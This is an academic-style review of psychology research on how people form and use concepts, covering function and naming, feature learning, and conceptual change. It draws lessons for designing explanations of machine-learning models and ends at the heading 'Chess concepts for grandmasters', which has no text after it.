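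The second column shows that people don't name an object simply by judging its function. Misusing the mop ruined its function in the story but affected its name much less. Musker and Pavlick give the example of a bowl, which stays a bowl when someone uses it as a spoon but may stop being a bowl if someone flattens it. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) found a similar difference between naming and judging function in children. When asked what an object was, children followed the designer's intention only if the alternative use was one person's idiosyncrasy. They did not show this pattern when they judged the function of the same objects. Condry merges the two judgments when he says that a stone on a sheet of paper means "paper weight".

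A maker's intention may matter more than the mop experiment suggests. Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau (2011), in *Is the Centrality of Design History Function an Effect of Causal Knowledge?*, imagine someone who inherits an antique sewing machine in a beautiful cabinet and uses it as a table. If a guest admires the table, the owner will probably explain that it is really a sewing machine. Later studies using other methods found the same preference for original purpose over current use that Rips did, at various ages and in more than one culture.

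Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau tested whether people care about the original purpose only because it causes an object's other properties. They invented three artifacts, including a net called a "fish-catcher", and varied five facts about each. In the net's stories, the maker had wanted to catch fish or to carry stones, the net was whole or had holes, the user meant to fish or was only playing, the user handled it correctly or incorrectly, and it caught fish or didn't. Two options for each fact gave 32 stories, and 30 students rated all 32 for one of the artifacts.

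The maker's intention, the object's structure and the outcome all affected whether students called the object a fish-catcher, but the user's goal and action had no reliable effect. Students therefore gave weight to why someone had made the net even when they knew what state it was in and whether it had caught anything. Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau conclude that causal knowledge doesn't explain this influence. The name may explain some of it. Unlike "mop", "fish-catcher" states a purpose, and students may have been reluctant to apply it to something meant for carrying stones.

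Both sets of experiments used only three objects, and participants read stories about them instead of handling them. Musker and Pavlick also gave the mop, pencil and whistle stories to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human ones. GPT-4 has never handled a mop, so this pattern alone can't establish that people's answers come from experience of how mops work. People may partly be drawing on how others talk about mops.

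### When children name things by function

Children often have to learn an object's name before they know much about the object, so they provide another test. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name such as "dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. The children mostly chose objects of the same shape, even if they differed in size or material. In the researchers' later experiments, children under about five still went by shape when they knew what the object did, while adults gave more weight to function.

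Smith, Jones and Landau (1996), in *Naming in young children*, ask whether a "dumb attentional mechanism" might lead children to attend to shape when they hear a new name. On this view, children do so out of habit, without working out what the object is for. The properties children attend to depend on the objects in front of them and on the task.

Other researchers found that children use function much earlier. In *The role of the structure of parts and of the overall object* (2006), even young children extended a new name only to objects that could perform the function, although similar appearance constrained them more than it did adults. In *Was It Designed To Do That?* (2008), Asher and Kemler Nelson let three- and four-year-olds ask adults about unfamiliar objects. Some children saw a function that made sense of the object's structure, while others saw one that was possible but implausible.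 The second group asked more follow-up questions about function, as though they had not yet learned what the object was for.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Truxaw et al. (2006) report an argument by Diesendruck, Markson and Bloom that children rely on an artifact's shape because it indicates what the artifact was designed to do. If so, a child who sorts by shape may be interested in purpose. This is plausible for a cup, whose shape is closely related to drinking, but less so for an object whose working parts are hidden.

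Chaigneau and Barsalou's review suggests why the experiments gave different results. Function influences naming, classification and inference most when people understand the relations that produce it. A child can see how a hook catches a ring, but a child who hears a closed box play a tune can't see which features another box would need to do the same, so shape may be the best guide available.

### What context changes

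In 1982, Lawrence Barsalou tested whether everything people know about a thing comes to mind each time they read its name. Participants read a sentence that mentioned a thing and then quickly judged whether it had a certain property. The sentence made little difference to their speed for some properties, such as a skunk's smell, but a clear difference for others. For example, people were quicker to agree that one can walk on a roof after a sentence about a roof creaking under a repairman than after one unrelated to walking. Barsalou called the first kind of property context-independent and the second context-dependent.

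He also studied ad hoc categories, which people make up for an immediate purpose, such as "things to save from a burning house". Citing the same 1982 paper, Bloch-Mullins (2018), in *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality*, reports that people rated pairs of members of an ad hoc category, such as "things that can float", as more similar when they saw the category's name.

The result supports Condry's claim that a situation affects which features people use. It is also a problem for any theory that says people classify things by similarity alone. Bloch-Mullins quotes the psychologist Douglas Medin's remark that a zebra would be more similar to a barber's pole than to a horse if stripes counted for enough. Similarity depends on how much each feature counts, and she argues that people's goals and their knowledge of causes help determine this.

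People think about different features of a basketball in different situations. Players on the court think about how it bounces, someone packing a car thinks about how much room it takes up, and someone who has fallen out of a boat thinks about whether it will keep them afloat. The ball belongs with a hoop in the first situation, with suitcases in the second and with a life jacket in the third. The theory that the meaning of "basketball" is just the set of features a situation calls up can explain these differences, and also why nobody could list in advance everything a basketball might be good for.

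Such an account has more difficulty explaining why the ball in the lake is still a basketball. A swimmer who gets back to shore with it would not say that it had been a life jacket in the water. The account also doesn't explain how the swimmer knew that the ball would float. Someone who has never used a basketball to stay afloat has to infer this from something they already knew on the court but had no use for there, for instance that the ball is full of air.

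Caplan and Barr point out a related gap in the evidence. In many experiments on context, participants rate how good an example of a category something is. A penguin might be a poor example of a bird in Montreal and a good one in the Antarctic, but it is clearly a bird in both places. A change in those ratings therefore doesn't show that membership has changed.

Judgments of typicality and category membership usually agree. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's study, *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged 540 pairs of items and categories. They were consistent about clear members, such as chairs as furniture, and clear non-members, such as cucumbers, but inconsistent about borderline cases, such as bookends. Hampton reanalysed these data and found that membership mostly followed typicality, but with systematic exceptions. An item's appearance tended to raise its typicality, while its underlying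 nature tended to raise the chance that people would count it as a member. How context affects one judgment is therefore an unreliable guide to how it affects the other.

### Stable knowledge or knowledge assembled on the spot

Philosophers disagree about whether to count knowledge that varies with context as part of a concept. In *Doing Without Concepts* (2009), Edouard Machery defines the concept of a thing as the knowledge about it that people retrieve by default, meaning immediately and in any context. He argues that this definition covers at least three things: prototypes, exemplars and theories. They store different kinds of information, and people use them in different ways, so he recommends that psychologists study each separately and stop using the word "concept".

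Machery has a good reason for insisting that the body of knowledge is stable, since this would explain why people classify most things in much the same way from one day to the next. The philosopher Löhr replies that knowledge can vary with context and still produce regular behaviour. The belief that dogs bark may come to mind in nearly every situation that involves dogs, without belonging to a fixed set of beliefs that always come to mind together. Löhr also denies that the content of stored knowledge explains how people classify. Someone who had stored the false belief that barking animals are cats, but never retrieved it at the relevant moment, would still recognize dogs correctly. On this view, psychologists should study how memory makes the right information available at the right time, and it may do so in the same way for prototypes, exemplars and theories.

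Barsalou's experiment doesn't decide between Machery and Löhr. Machery can count the skunk's smell as part of the concept and treat the fact that people can walk on roofs as background knowledge. Löhr can say that the smell is available in more situations. Refuting Löhr would require a property that people retrieve in every possible context, and an experiment can only test a few contexts. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to count as part of a concept. But both accounts need knowledge that outlasts any one situation, and Condry's definition of meaning as the features associated with a symbol in a context doesn't specify where that knowledge is.

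### Form and function as a design rule

A change to a model's form can matter even when its purpose stays the same, so designers cannot choose the form for convenience alone. If someone replaces the mop's cloth with plastic, its purpose is unchanged but it no longer works. Similarly, a bank could replace income with postcode in a model that predicts whether people will repay loans. The model would have the same purpose and might be about as accurate on average, but it would now treat two neighbours with very different incomes alike. A loan officer who knew only the model's purpose would have no reason to expect this.

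Developers should therefore tell users what a model is for and roughly how it gets its results. If Chaigneau and Barsalou are right that function matters most to people who understand what produces it, stating a model's purpose may do little for users who don't understand how it works. The statement also has to be specific. "Detects anomalies" is too broad because it covers many models that do different things, just as a definition of "boat" is too broad if it includes life preservers.

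The sewing machine example is relevant to Condry's advice to fit a model into a familiar process. If a hospital stops using a scan score to pick out urgent cases and starts using it as a second opinion, the experiments on original purpose suggest that staff may still read a high score as a sign of urgency. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments used a predictive model, but a hospital could check it by asking staff what a score means before and after the change.

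Many labels that models use don't name artifacts. A program that reads scans may need the label "malignant", and one that identifies birds may need "wing". Tumours have no designer whose intentions could settle what they are. Malt and Johnson point out that people treat natural kinds differently from artifacts. Even an untypical bird such as a penguin is fully a bird, while a lamp is only a marginal piece of furniture. Psychologists have usually looked for the core of natural kind concepts in an underlying trait, such as a species' genetic code. Hampton notes that words can also have both a strict technical meaning and a looser everyday one. A pathologist and a patient may therefore understand "malignant" differently even when both know what the program is for.

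## Experiments on how categories create features

A pathologist and a patient who look at the same slide may see different parts in it. The experiments on sweaters, boats and mops could not have revealed this difference, because participants read descriptions in which the researchers had already named the features. The cards used by Bruner, Goodnow and Austin had the same limitation, since anyone could see their colours, shapes and borders. According to Medin, earlier researchers on categories habitually assumed that people represented an object by a fixed set of features, and that only the attention they paid to each feature could change.

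In *The development of features in object concepts*, Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998) argued that people also create new features when a category requires them. By "feature" they meant something that works as a single unit in the mind, whether or not the person is aware of it. A feature is useful if it marks what the members of a category have in common or distinguishes them from members of other categories.

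### Fixed-space and flexible-space learning

Many theories assume a fixed set of features. For example, Irving Biederman's theory of object recognition describes every object as a combination of 36 simple shapes, such as cones and cylinders. Schyns and colleagues think that any fixed set will be either too coarse or too fine. Two diagonal bars and a horizontal one are useful for recognizing a capital A, but they work poorly for telling ellipses apart. Pixels can describe any picture, but two symmetrical pictures may have no pixels in common, so a learner who starts with pixels still has to discover symmetry.

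They therefore distinguish two kinds of category learning. In fixed-space learning, people can represent the new category with features they already have, so they only need to find the right combination or pay more attention to some of them. In flexible-space learning, their existing features can't represent the new category, so they have to add a feature.

In *Learning Features of Representation in Conceptual Context*, Rodet and Schyns (1994) imagine a Martian who has never seen anything from Earth. The Martian learns about drinking glasses on the first day and forms the feature "cylinder". On the second day it sees mugs, which are also cylinders, so it needs the feature "handle" to tell them from glasses. A Martian who sees mugs first has no reason to separate the handle from the rest, so it may treat the whole shape of a mug as one feature and add "cylinder" only when it sees glasses.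 Both Martians can sort glasses from mugs without a mistake, but they use different features.

### Sharper discrimination

Training can also change how well people use a feature they already have. In a 1994 experiment by Robert Goldstone, people practised sorting squares into categories by size or by brightness. They then saw two squares at a time and judged whether they were identical. Schyns and colleagues report that people noticed differences in size better if size had mattered during training than if it had been irrelevant or they had not been trained. The same was true of brightness. The improvement was greatest at the boundary between the two categories but extended to other values. In one case, training made people worse than untrained people at noticing differences that had been irrelevant to the sorting.

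Goldstone's participants could already see size and brightness before training, so the result is evidence that they learned to make finer distinctions within existing features, not that they acquired a new one. It also does not prove that the squares looked different to them after training. Comparing two squares requires attending to both and briefly remembering them, and training might have improved either ability.

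Training people to separate a colour's brightness from its saturation, or how vivid it is, comes closer to feature creation. Most adults find it hard to attend to brightness without also attending to saturation. With training, they can learn to do so, which gives them two features where they used to have one.

### Martian rocks and Martian cells

To study feature creation, researchers needed objects without obvious parts. Schyns and Gregory Murphy used "Martian rocks", lumpy three-dimensional shapes that people at first divided up in many different ways. All the rocks in a category shared a few adjoining lumps, while the rest of each rock was random. One rule of perception predicts that people divide a shape where its surface bends inwards most sharply. But when people outlined the rocks' parts after learning the categories, they tended to outline the lumps that identified the category, even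 where the rule predicted other divisions.

Schyns and colleagues argue that attention alone can't explain this result, because people would have needed a ready-made feature for every group of lumps that might become important. But the experimenters asked people to outline the parts they thought were relevant, and someone could do that by marking what had been useful in training, without seeing the rock any differently.

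Rodet and Schyns used "Martian cells", which were grey circles containing dark blobs, slightly blurred to look like cells under a microscope. In their first experiment, 24 students looked at ten cells. Half the students saw five cells that contained blob *a* and five that contained *b* and *c* joined together. The other half saw five cells that contained *a* and *b* joined together and five that contained *c*. All the cells also contained irrelevant blobs.

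The students then circled the parts of new cells. When all three blobs were joined, students who had seen *b* and *c* together tended to divide the shape into *a* and *bc*, while those who had seen *a* and *b* together tended to divide it into *ab* and *c*. Each group also tended to circle its own familiar pair as a single part and to split the other group's pair in two. If the training had no effect, a difference as large as this last one would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

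The second experiment tested whether the order of learning matters, as it did for the Martians with the mugs. Twenty students learned two categories, X and XY. Cells in X contained blob *x*, and cells in XY contained *x* joined to *y*. Some learned X first and others XY first. Afterwards the two groups did about equally well on new cells. Those who learned X first classified 97% of the X cells correctly, and the others classified 94% correctly. Both groups classified 81% of the XY cells correctly.

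The two groups differed on cells that contained *x* and *y* in separate places. Students who had learned X first tended to call these cells XY, while students who had learned XY first tended to call them X. The difference was statistically significant, but only narrowly. When students circled the parts they had seen, those who had learned XY first mostly circled *x* and ignored *y*.

Schyns and Rodet (1997), in *Categorization creates functional features*, ruled out a simple explanation of this result that involves no new features. No category in the earlier experiment depended on *y* alone, so the students who began with XY may just have ignored it. The new experiment added a category Y, whose cells contained *y* but not *x*. Some participants learned the categories in the order X, Y, XY and others in the order XY, X, Y. All of them could then classify X, Y and XY cells reliably, so they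 must all have noticed and used both blobs. They still disagreed about cells in which the blobs were apart.

| Order of learning | Name for cells with *x* and *y* apart | Features suggested by computer simulations |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, XY | XY | *x*, *y* |
| XY, X, Y | X or Y | *xy*, *x*, *y* |

People who began with XY behaved as if the joined shape was a feature of its own. They couldn't find that shape in the cells with separated blobs, so they named those cells after one of the blobs. If everyone had represented the cells with just *x* and *y*, the order should have made no difference. Each blob identified one category in both groups, so both groups had the same reason to attend to it. Everyone should have thought of an XY cell as any cell containing *x* and *y*, even if the blobs were apart.

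Schyns and colleagues also describe an experiment with a third category, XYZ, whose cells contained three joined blobs. People who already knew X and Y could recognize these cells from *x* and *y*, which is fixed-space learning. People who already knew X and XY needed the new feature *z*, because *x* and *y* together already meant XY. So only the people with *z* should be able to tell XY cells from XYZ cells. But Schyns and colleagues write that the people who had learned X and Y were the ones who could tell them apart. Either they swapped the two groups in their summary, or the result contradicts their theory.

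### New features or new combinations

In commentaries published with the article by Schyns and colleagues, several researchers dispute that these features are new. Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks argue that people can make all the distinctions they need by combining a fixed set of features in different ways. They think the order of learning affected which combinations seemed useful. Someone who learns X and Y first has a reason to reuse *x* and *y* when they encounter XY, but someone who starts with XY has no earlier categories to draw on.

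One can extend their argument to the cells with separated blobs. People who began with XY may have represented it as "*x* touching *y*", which uses two old features and a familiar spatial relation. They would then reject cells in which the blobs were apart, as people did in the experiment.

Braisby and Franks also repeat the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a wholly new feature. To learn it, a person would already need some way to express it, so the feature wouldn't be new.

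In their commentary, Hummel and Kellman (1998), in *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, ask what it would mean for a new feature not to be derivable from old ones. They consider three answers:

- The new feature can't be computed from the old ones at all. They call this absurd, because the visual system has to compute every feature from what the eye supplies.
- The new feature is not a weighted sum of old ones. This is possible, but the hidden layers of ordinary neural networks already compute such features, so it would be a modest discovery.
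- The new feature is an abstract property such as squareness. No list of patterns on the retina defines a square, because there could always be another square that is not on the list. This is the answer that interests them most, but they know of no demonstration of how anyone learns such a property.

Schyns and colleagues anticipated parts of these objections. They accept that every visual feature depends on signals from the eye. They also accept that no direct test can show that someone lacked a feature before training, because a person who has a feature but gives it no weight behaves just like a person who doesn't have it. They reply that the same difficulty makes the rival theory too easy to defend, since anyone who can choose the features and their weights after seeing the results can explain any result.

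They propose a test to challenge the idea that a new feature is a combination of old ones. Seeing *xy* should briefly make people quicker to respond to *x* or *y* on its own if they recognize *xy* by finding *x* and *y*, but not if *xy* is a single unit. The test could distinguish a new feature from "*x* touching *y*", but they report no results from it for the Martian cells.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that people with different training treat different parts of the same object as units, but weaker evidence that these units are new in any sense Fodor would have to accept.

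The first part matters more to a designer. Lee Brooks, another commentator, gives examples from medical training. One sign of lupus is a "butterfly rash", which spreads across the nose and both cheeks. New students know what butterflies and rashes look like, but they still have to learn which rashes count as butterfly rashes. Likewise, "vesicles" (small blisters) look different in contact dermatitis and in herpes, and dermatologists can explain the difference if asked, though they use one word for both. A program that reports a butterfly rash will be of little use to a student who hasn't yet learned to recognize one, even if a philosopher might say that learning to do so only combines old features.

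### Features from what occurs together

Perruchet and Vinter (1998) object to a different part of the theory. If people create features because a category requires them, someone has to tell them which objects belong to which category. Perruchet and Vinter argue that people form features without such feedback, as a by-product of attending to what they see. The first experiment with Martian cells supports them, since Rodet and Schyns did not tell the students that the ten cells formed two categories. For half the students, *b* always came attached to *c*, which may have been enough for them to see the pair as one part.

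In *A rational model of the effects of distributional information on feature learning*, Austerweil and Griffiths (2011) worked out mathematically how an ideal learner would use information about which parts occur together. Suppose a shop sells lamps with three kinds of base and three kinds of shade. If each base always comes with the same shade, there are only three different lamps, and a learner can describe them with three features, one for each lamp, instead of six for the separate bases and shades. If every base comes with every shade, there are nine different lamps, so the learner needs fewer features to describe the parts than to describe whole lamps. A brass lamp with a green shade would therefore have one feature in the first case and two in the second.

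In the model, table *X* has one row for each object and one column for each pixel. The learner looks for two smaller tables, *Z* and *Y*, whose product is close to *X*. Table *Z* records whether each object has each feature, with a 1 for yes and a 0 for no, and table *Y* contains a picture of each feature. Laying the pictures of an object's features on top of each other rebuilds the object.

Many pairs of tables give the same product, just as many pairs of numbers multiply to 2. Austerweil and Griffiths choose between them with Bayes' rule:

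*P*(*Z*, *Y* | *X*) ∝ *P*(*X* | *Z*, *Y*) × *P*(*Z*) × *P*(*Y*)

The left side is the probability of a set of features given the objects. On the right, the first term is high if the features reproduce the objects well, and the other two express what the learner expected beforehand. The model does not fix the number of features in advance. *Z* may have infinitely many columns, but its prior distribution, the Indian buffet process, makes all but a finite number empty and gives higher probability to tables with few features. The model therefore adds a feature only if it improves the description of the objects enough to justify the extra complexity.

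Austerweil and Griffiths tested the model's main prediction in four experiments, three with pictures and one with conceptual material. People inferred different features for the same four objects, depending on how the parts were distributed across the objects they had seen. These features also affected which new objects they thought would share a property. Principal component analysis, a standard method that describes data by the directions in which they vary most, could not reproduce the results.

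The model gets all the objects at once, so by itself it can't explain why it mattered whether people learned X or XY first. In *Constructing flexible feature representations using nonparametric Bayesian inference*, Austerweil (2012) extended the model to include the effects of categories, and added a version that learns features one step at a time, which lets it reproduce an order effect. Category feedback and co-occurrence can both influence which features people form, so a complete theory would need to include both.

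People may also agree about unfamiliar objects without any training. In *Human shape perception spontaneously discovers the biological origin* (Dehn et al.), people arranged 3D-printed models of cells by similarity and rated them on eight visual dimensions. They had never seen such shapes, but they agreed closely with each other, and their groups matched the cells' biological classes. Real cells grow by regular processes that leave traces in their shape, whereas the experimenters put irrelevant blobs into the Martian cells. Past learning may therefore have less influence on how people perceive natural objects than the Martian experiments suggest. However, similar groupings do not prove that people use similar features, since the two Martians would also have agreed about which objects were mugs.

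### Making descriptions for visual puzzles

Blobs and lamp parts are present in the picture, but people also come up with features that they have to work out. *Perception and Simulation During Concept Learning* (Weitnauer, Goldstone and Ritter, 2023) studies this with puzzles based on those of the Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard. A Bongard problem has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to find a rule that separates them. The rule might be that each left-hand picture has two lines of equal length, one of which the solver has to imagine because it isn't drawn. Very few people would include that comparison in their first description of the picture.

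Weitnauer and colleagues made 36 new puzzles in which the pictures show physical scenes. Some of the rules concern what is about to happen, such as whether two objects will collide, or how an object would react to a push. For these rules, solvers have to simulate the scene in their heads because the feature isn't directly visible in the picture.

An older branch of machine learning, constructive induction, also aimed to make new features. Michalski, one of its founders, wanted programs to produce descriptions like those of human experts. If the members of a category are 71, 74 and 78 centimetres tall, a constructive induction program can form the feature "between 70 and 80 centimetres". It can also combine "square" and "red" into "square and red". Schyns and colleagues object that these programs start from symbols, which already contain somebody's interpretation of the object. A person can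 see the letter X as two crossing lines or as a V standing on an upside-down V. A program that receives the X only as "two crossing lines" lacks the information it needs to find the V.

PATHS, a model built by Weitnauer and colleagues, detects a few features of a scene, combines them into possible rules, and uses those rules to select what to look for next. It solves many of the physical puzzles, but not all.

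PATHS and people both did better when similar scenes from different categories were side by side, and worse when similar scenes from the same category were. This makes sense if solvers look for differences between categories and for what members of one category have in common. Two nearly identical scenes from different categories differ in very few ways, so the important difference is easy to notice. If the scenes come from the same category, they share many features, most of them irrelevant.

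### When users and models divide things differently

Condry cites Schyns and colleagues to explain where the building blocks of concepts come from. Their main finding is that these blocks depend on what each person has learned to tell apart. They write that "someone's unitary concept might be someone else's decomposable structure". This complicates Condry's proposal, because his front end would have to allow for users who know different features.

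A model's features also depend on the data used to derive them. In another of the commentaries, Hervé Abdi, Dominique Valentin and Betty Edelman used principal component analysis to derive features from pictures of White faces, then described 160 new White faces and 160 Japanese faces with those features. The Japanese faces were more similar to each other in these descriptions than the White faces were, much as people often find it harder to distinguish faces of another race. A user who grew up in Japan would see differences between the Japanese faces that these features barely captured. The same kind of mismatch can arise whether designers choose a model's concepts or let the model learn them.

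People can use the same name for different parts of an object. Jean-Pierre Thibaut gave people the name of a category of unfamiliar creatures and asked them to mark and name the parts. Different people called the same part a head, a leg or a body. If a program labels a part "leg" without marking it, users may look for it in different places.

Before choosing labels, designers can ask future users to outline the parts of some typical inputs, as Schyns and Murphy did with the rocks, and then compare the outlines with the regions the model uses. They can also test the model and its users on unusual combinations. In the cell experiment, only the cells with separated blobs revealed that the two groups of students had different features; ordinary X and XY cells did not. Likewise, designers need pictures of handles on things other than mugs to check whether a model's "handle" is the same as a user's.

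Where the features differ, a designer can sometimes teach users a new one. The student in Barbiero and colleagues' example could think only in weighted sums, so could not follow a model that outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Schyns and colleagues point out that this problem becomes easy with a third feature, which is 1 when the two inputs match and 0 when they don't. The student then only has to answer yes when the third feature is 0. But people may need long practice to learn a feature, as radiologists do to read X-rays, and a bank customer who wants to know why a loan was refused will not put in that practice.

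A program's output may change what its users see. Brooks describes experiments in which doctors and medical students looked at photographs of patients, each with a clear sign of a disease. Both groups overlooked many of the signs. Their diagnostic accuracy rose by 20% when someone described the signs to them, and they reported 15% to 30% more of the signs when someone suggested the correct diagnosis. With that suggestion, the students, at least, became better at telling whether a sign was present, not just more willing to say it was. A program that gives its diagnosis before the doctor examines the patient could have the same effect. However, the suggestions in these experiments were correct, so developers would still need to test what doctors see when the program is wrong.

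## Studies of conceptual change in children, scientists and people taught by machines

Psychologists use the term conceptual change for learning that requires people to split, merge or replace concepts. They distinguish it from learning new facts with existing concepts. Someone who finds out that penguins eat krill knows more about penguins, but still means the same thing by "penguin". A medical student who learns to recognize a butterfly rash can likewise keep every concept they had before.

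### How one concept becomes two

In *On Differentiation*, Carol Smith, Susan Carey and Marianne Wiser (1985) studied what children between three and nine understand about weight and density. Weight is a property of an object and density is a property of its material, so a log can weigh more than a steel marble even though steel is denser than wood. The younger children used "heavy" for both. The density of the material affected their answers about an object's weight, and the object's weight affected their answers about its material.

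A child who had an adult's concept of weight and lacked only density would get the questions about weight right. These children got some of them wrong, so they seem to have had a single concept that covered parts of both. Carey and her colleagues also found that many young children think a tiny piece of styrofoam weighs nothing. This makes sense if they understand weight as how heavy a thing feels in the hand. An adult would object that if all the crumbs of a block weighed nothing, the block would weigh nothing too.

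*When Heat and Temperature Were One* (Wiser and Carey, 1983) examines the work of the Accademia del Cimento, a group of experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence who had thermometers but didn't distinguish heat from temperature. Joseph Black distinguished them in the eighteenth century. When a fire warms a bucket of melting ice, the thermometer stays at zero until the ice is gone, although the fire supplies heat the whole time. Anyone who thinks heat and temperature are one quantity has to say that it is both rising and staying the same. More facts about that quantity wouldn't resolve the contradiction, so Black needed two concepts.

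In *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985) and later work, Carey argues that concepts can also merge, as when children who thought of animals and plants as quite separate come to see both as living things. She thinks such changes tend to happen together because the concepts in a theory depend on each other. For example, it is hard to understand density without some idea of volume and the matter that fills it.

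This again raises Fodor's question of how anyone can learn a concept they can't yet express. Carey's answer in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) is a process she calls bootstrapping. Learners first pick up a set of symbols and the relations between them, with little idea of what the symbols mean, and then use analogies to give them meaning. A pupil might memorize that weight equals density times volume, and later see drawings of boxes in which the number of dots per box stands for density and the total number of dots stands for weight. Fodor's supporters reply that the pupil could understand the drawings only if they could already think of density, but on either account the pupil needs much more than a definition.

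### Theories or fragments

Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff (1997), in *Words, Thoughts, and Theories*, take the comparison with science further, arguing that children revise their theories through the same mental processes as scientists. A child makes predictions from a theory, at first ignores or explains away the failures, and eventually adopts another theory. This would explain why children can persist in a wrong answer and then change several answers at around the same time. The comparison is weaker as an account of how children arrive at a new theory, because scientists design experiments, keep records and argue with colleagues, and a three-year-old does very little of this. Carey also compares children with scientists but stresses that children don't consciously examine their theories.

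Michelene Chi thinks some ideas are hard to correct because learners have assigned a thing to the wrong basic kind. Many students, for example, treat electric current as a substance that a battery contains and a bulb uses up, when it is a process. What they know about substances then leads them to wrong conclusions, and correcting these one at a time doesn't remove the cause. Chi therefore recommends teaching students about the right kind of process first. In her study with James Slotta, students who had this training before a lesson on electricity learned more from the lesson than students who hadn't.

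Andrea diSessa doubts that beginners have theories at all. He argues that their knowledge of physics consists of many small pieces that come from experience, such as the idea that more effort gives more result, and that which pieces come to mind depends on the situation. In one of his examples, something blocks the nozzle of a vacuum cleaner and the pitch of the motor rises. People often explain that the motor is working harder to overcome the obstacle, but it speeds up because it has less air to move. They can give their explanation using only the piece about effort, without a theory of motors.

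The two views make different predictions. If beginners have a theory of force, they should apply it consistently when the wording or the objects change. Christos Ioannides and Stella Vosniadou reported that most of the Greek children they interviewed used consistent meanings of "force". diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004) put similar questions to American students and found much less consistency. The dispute depends partly on how strictly researchers code the answers. Weight and density are a better case for Carey, because the children's errors follow from a single undivided concept, but this doesn't show that people have an equally orderly theory about everything they get wrong.

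A designer would need to give users with a wrong theory a reason to abandon it. If users instead have fragments of knowledge, changing the wording or the picture may be enough to bring a more suitable fragment to mind.

### What becomes of the old concepts

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, asked whether people on either side of a conceptual change can understand each other. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called their theories incommensurable, or without a common measure. In later essays, he restricted the claim to small groups of terms that get their meaning from one another. For example, many eighteenth-century chemists believed that materials release a substance called phlogiston when they burn, and Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". A historian can replace Priestley's phrase with "oxygen" in some places. But no modern word means "phlogiston",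 so a reader can't see from the replacement why Priestley chose the phrase.

Critics objected that historians explain phlogiston in modern English all the time. Kuhn replied that explaining a term is different from translating it. The historian has learned the old vocabulary, much as a child learns a first language, and can teach it to others without having a modern equivalent for each word. Condry describes a model's front end as a translation, but where Kuhn's distinction applies, users would need to be taught the model's concepts as well as given labels for them.

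Even successful lessons don't seem to remove the old concept. In *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions*, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The statements came from ten areas, including astronomy, evolution and mechanics. Everyday intuition and science agree on some of them, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", but conflict on others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". In all ten areas, students were slower and less accurate on statements where the two conflicted.

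Both example sentences say that one body revolves around another, so the difference is unlikely to come from the grammar. The students had also learned most of this science years earlier. It's less clear what survived of their earlier beliefs, because people could be slowed down by an intact childhood theory or by a few of diSessa's fragments, such as the impression that the sun moves across the sky. In either case, a user who passes a test on a new concept after training may still fall back on the old one when in a hurry.

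### When the user lacks the concept

Familiar terms only help people who already have the concept that the model's output requires. Suppose a program for planning heating systems outputs the true statement that a cold lake contains more heat than a boiling kettle. A user who does not distinguish heat from temperature will think this is a mistake, even though "heat" is a familiar word. An unfamiliar term might have served this user better, since they would at least have looked it up.

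Condry mentions that learning changes existing concepts and creates new ones, but none of his proposals is about teaching users a concept they lack. He draws on Carey and on Gopnik and Meltzoff only for the distinction between core and peripheral features.

### Teaching people with logic programs

In the 1980s, Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, held that the best kind of machine learning would teach people what the program had learned, so that they did the task better than if they had studied the same data on their own. He called this ultra-strong machine learning.

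Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested Michie's standard in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018) with Metagol, a system that learns logical rules from examples. Participants couldn't learn a relational concept, one that depends on how things are connected, from the examples alone, but they could apply it correctly once they had Metagol's definition. Some concepts therefore seem hard to discover but easy to understand from an explanation.

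A system like Metagol can invent intermediate concepts to shorten its rules. To define a grandparent, for instance, it might invent a relation *p* that holds between people and their mothers or fathers, and then define a grandparent as a *p* of a *p*. The system isn't given the name "parent" for this relation. In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that both such anonymous symbols and a program's complexity affected how well people understood the program. A name like "parent" lets readers use what they already know about parents.

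These participants probably didn't undergo conceptual change in Carey's sense. They could state the new relation with concepts they already had, and didn't have to give any up. The result is still encouraging for designers, because many of their users may be in the same position.

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) showed that explanations can also make people worse at a task. The researchers disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands so participants couldn't rely on experience. The board has nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Participants answered 15 questions about the best move, trained on nine more positions, then answered 15 more questions. During training, everyone saw the right answers, but only one group received explanations,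 in words and pictures, from a machine-learned program. The effect of the explanations is that group's accuracy minus the accuracy of people who learned without them, so a negative number means the explanations did harm.

People taught with the program's rules did significantly better than those who taught themselves if the rules were short and easy to carry out, and significantly worse if they were not. Ai and colleagues propose one limit on how many possible rules a learner has to search through and another on how much a person must keep in mind while using the rules. They estimate the number of possibilities to search as *m*^*n* × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*), where *m* is the number of rule templates, *p* the number of available concepts, *j* the most conditions a template can have and *n* the number of rules. With four templates, five concepts and at most two conditions per template, there are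 4 × 5³ = 500 possibilities for a single rule, 250,000 for a pair of rules and 125 million for three.

A suitable concept can make the rules much easier to use. In noughts and crosses, a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To find a move that guarantees a win on the next turn, a player could imagine every reply by the opponent and look for a winning answer to each. A player who has the concept of a pair can instead look for a move that gives them two pairs and leaves the opponent with none.

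The order of lessons also affects how well people understand them. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) found pairs of tasks where people understood more if they learned one before the other, and explanations of the earlier task helped with the later one. Teaching concepts in order of increasing complexity improved comprehension. A front end that shows all its explanations at once loses this benefit.

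### Chess concepts for grandmasters

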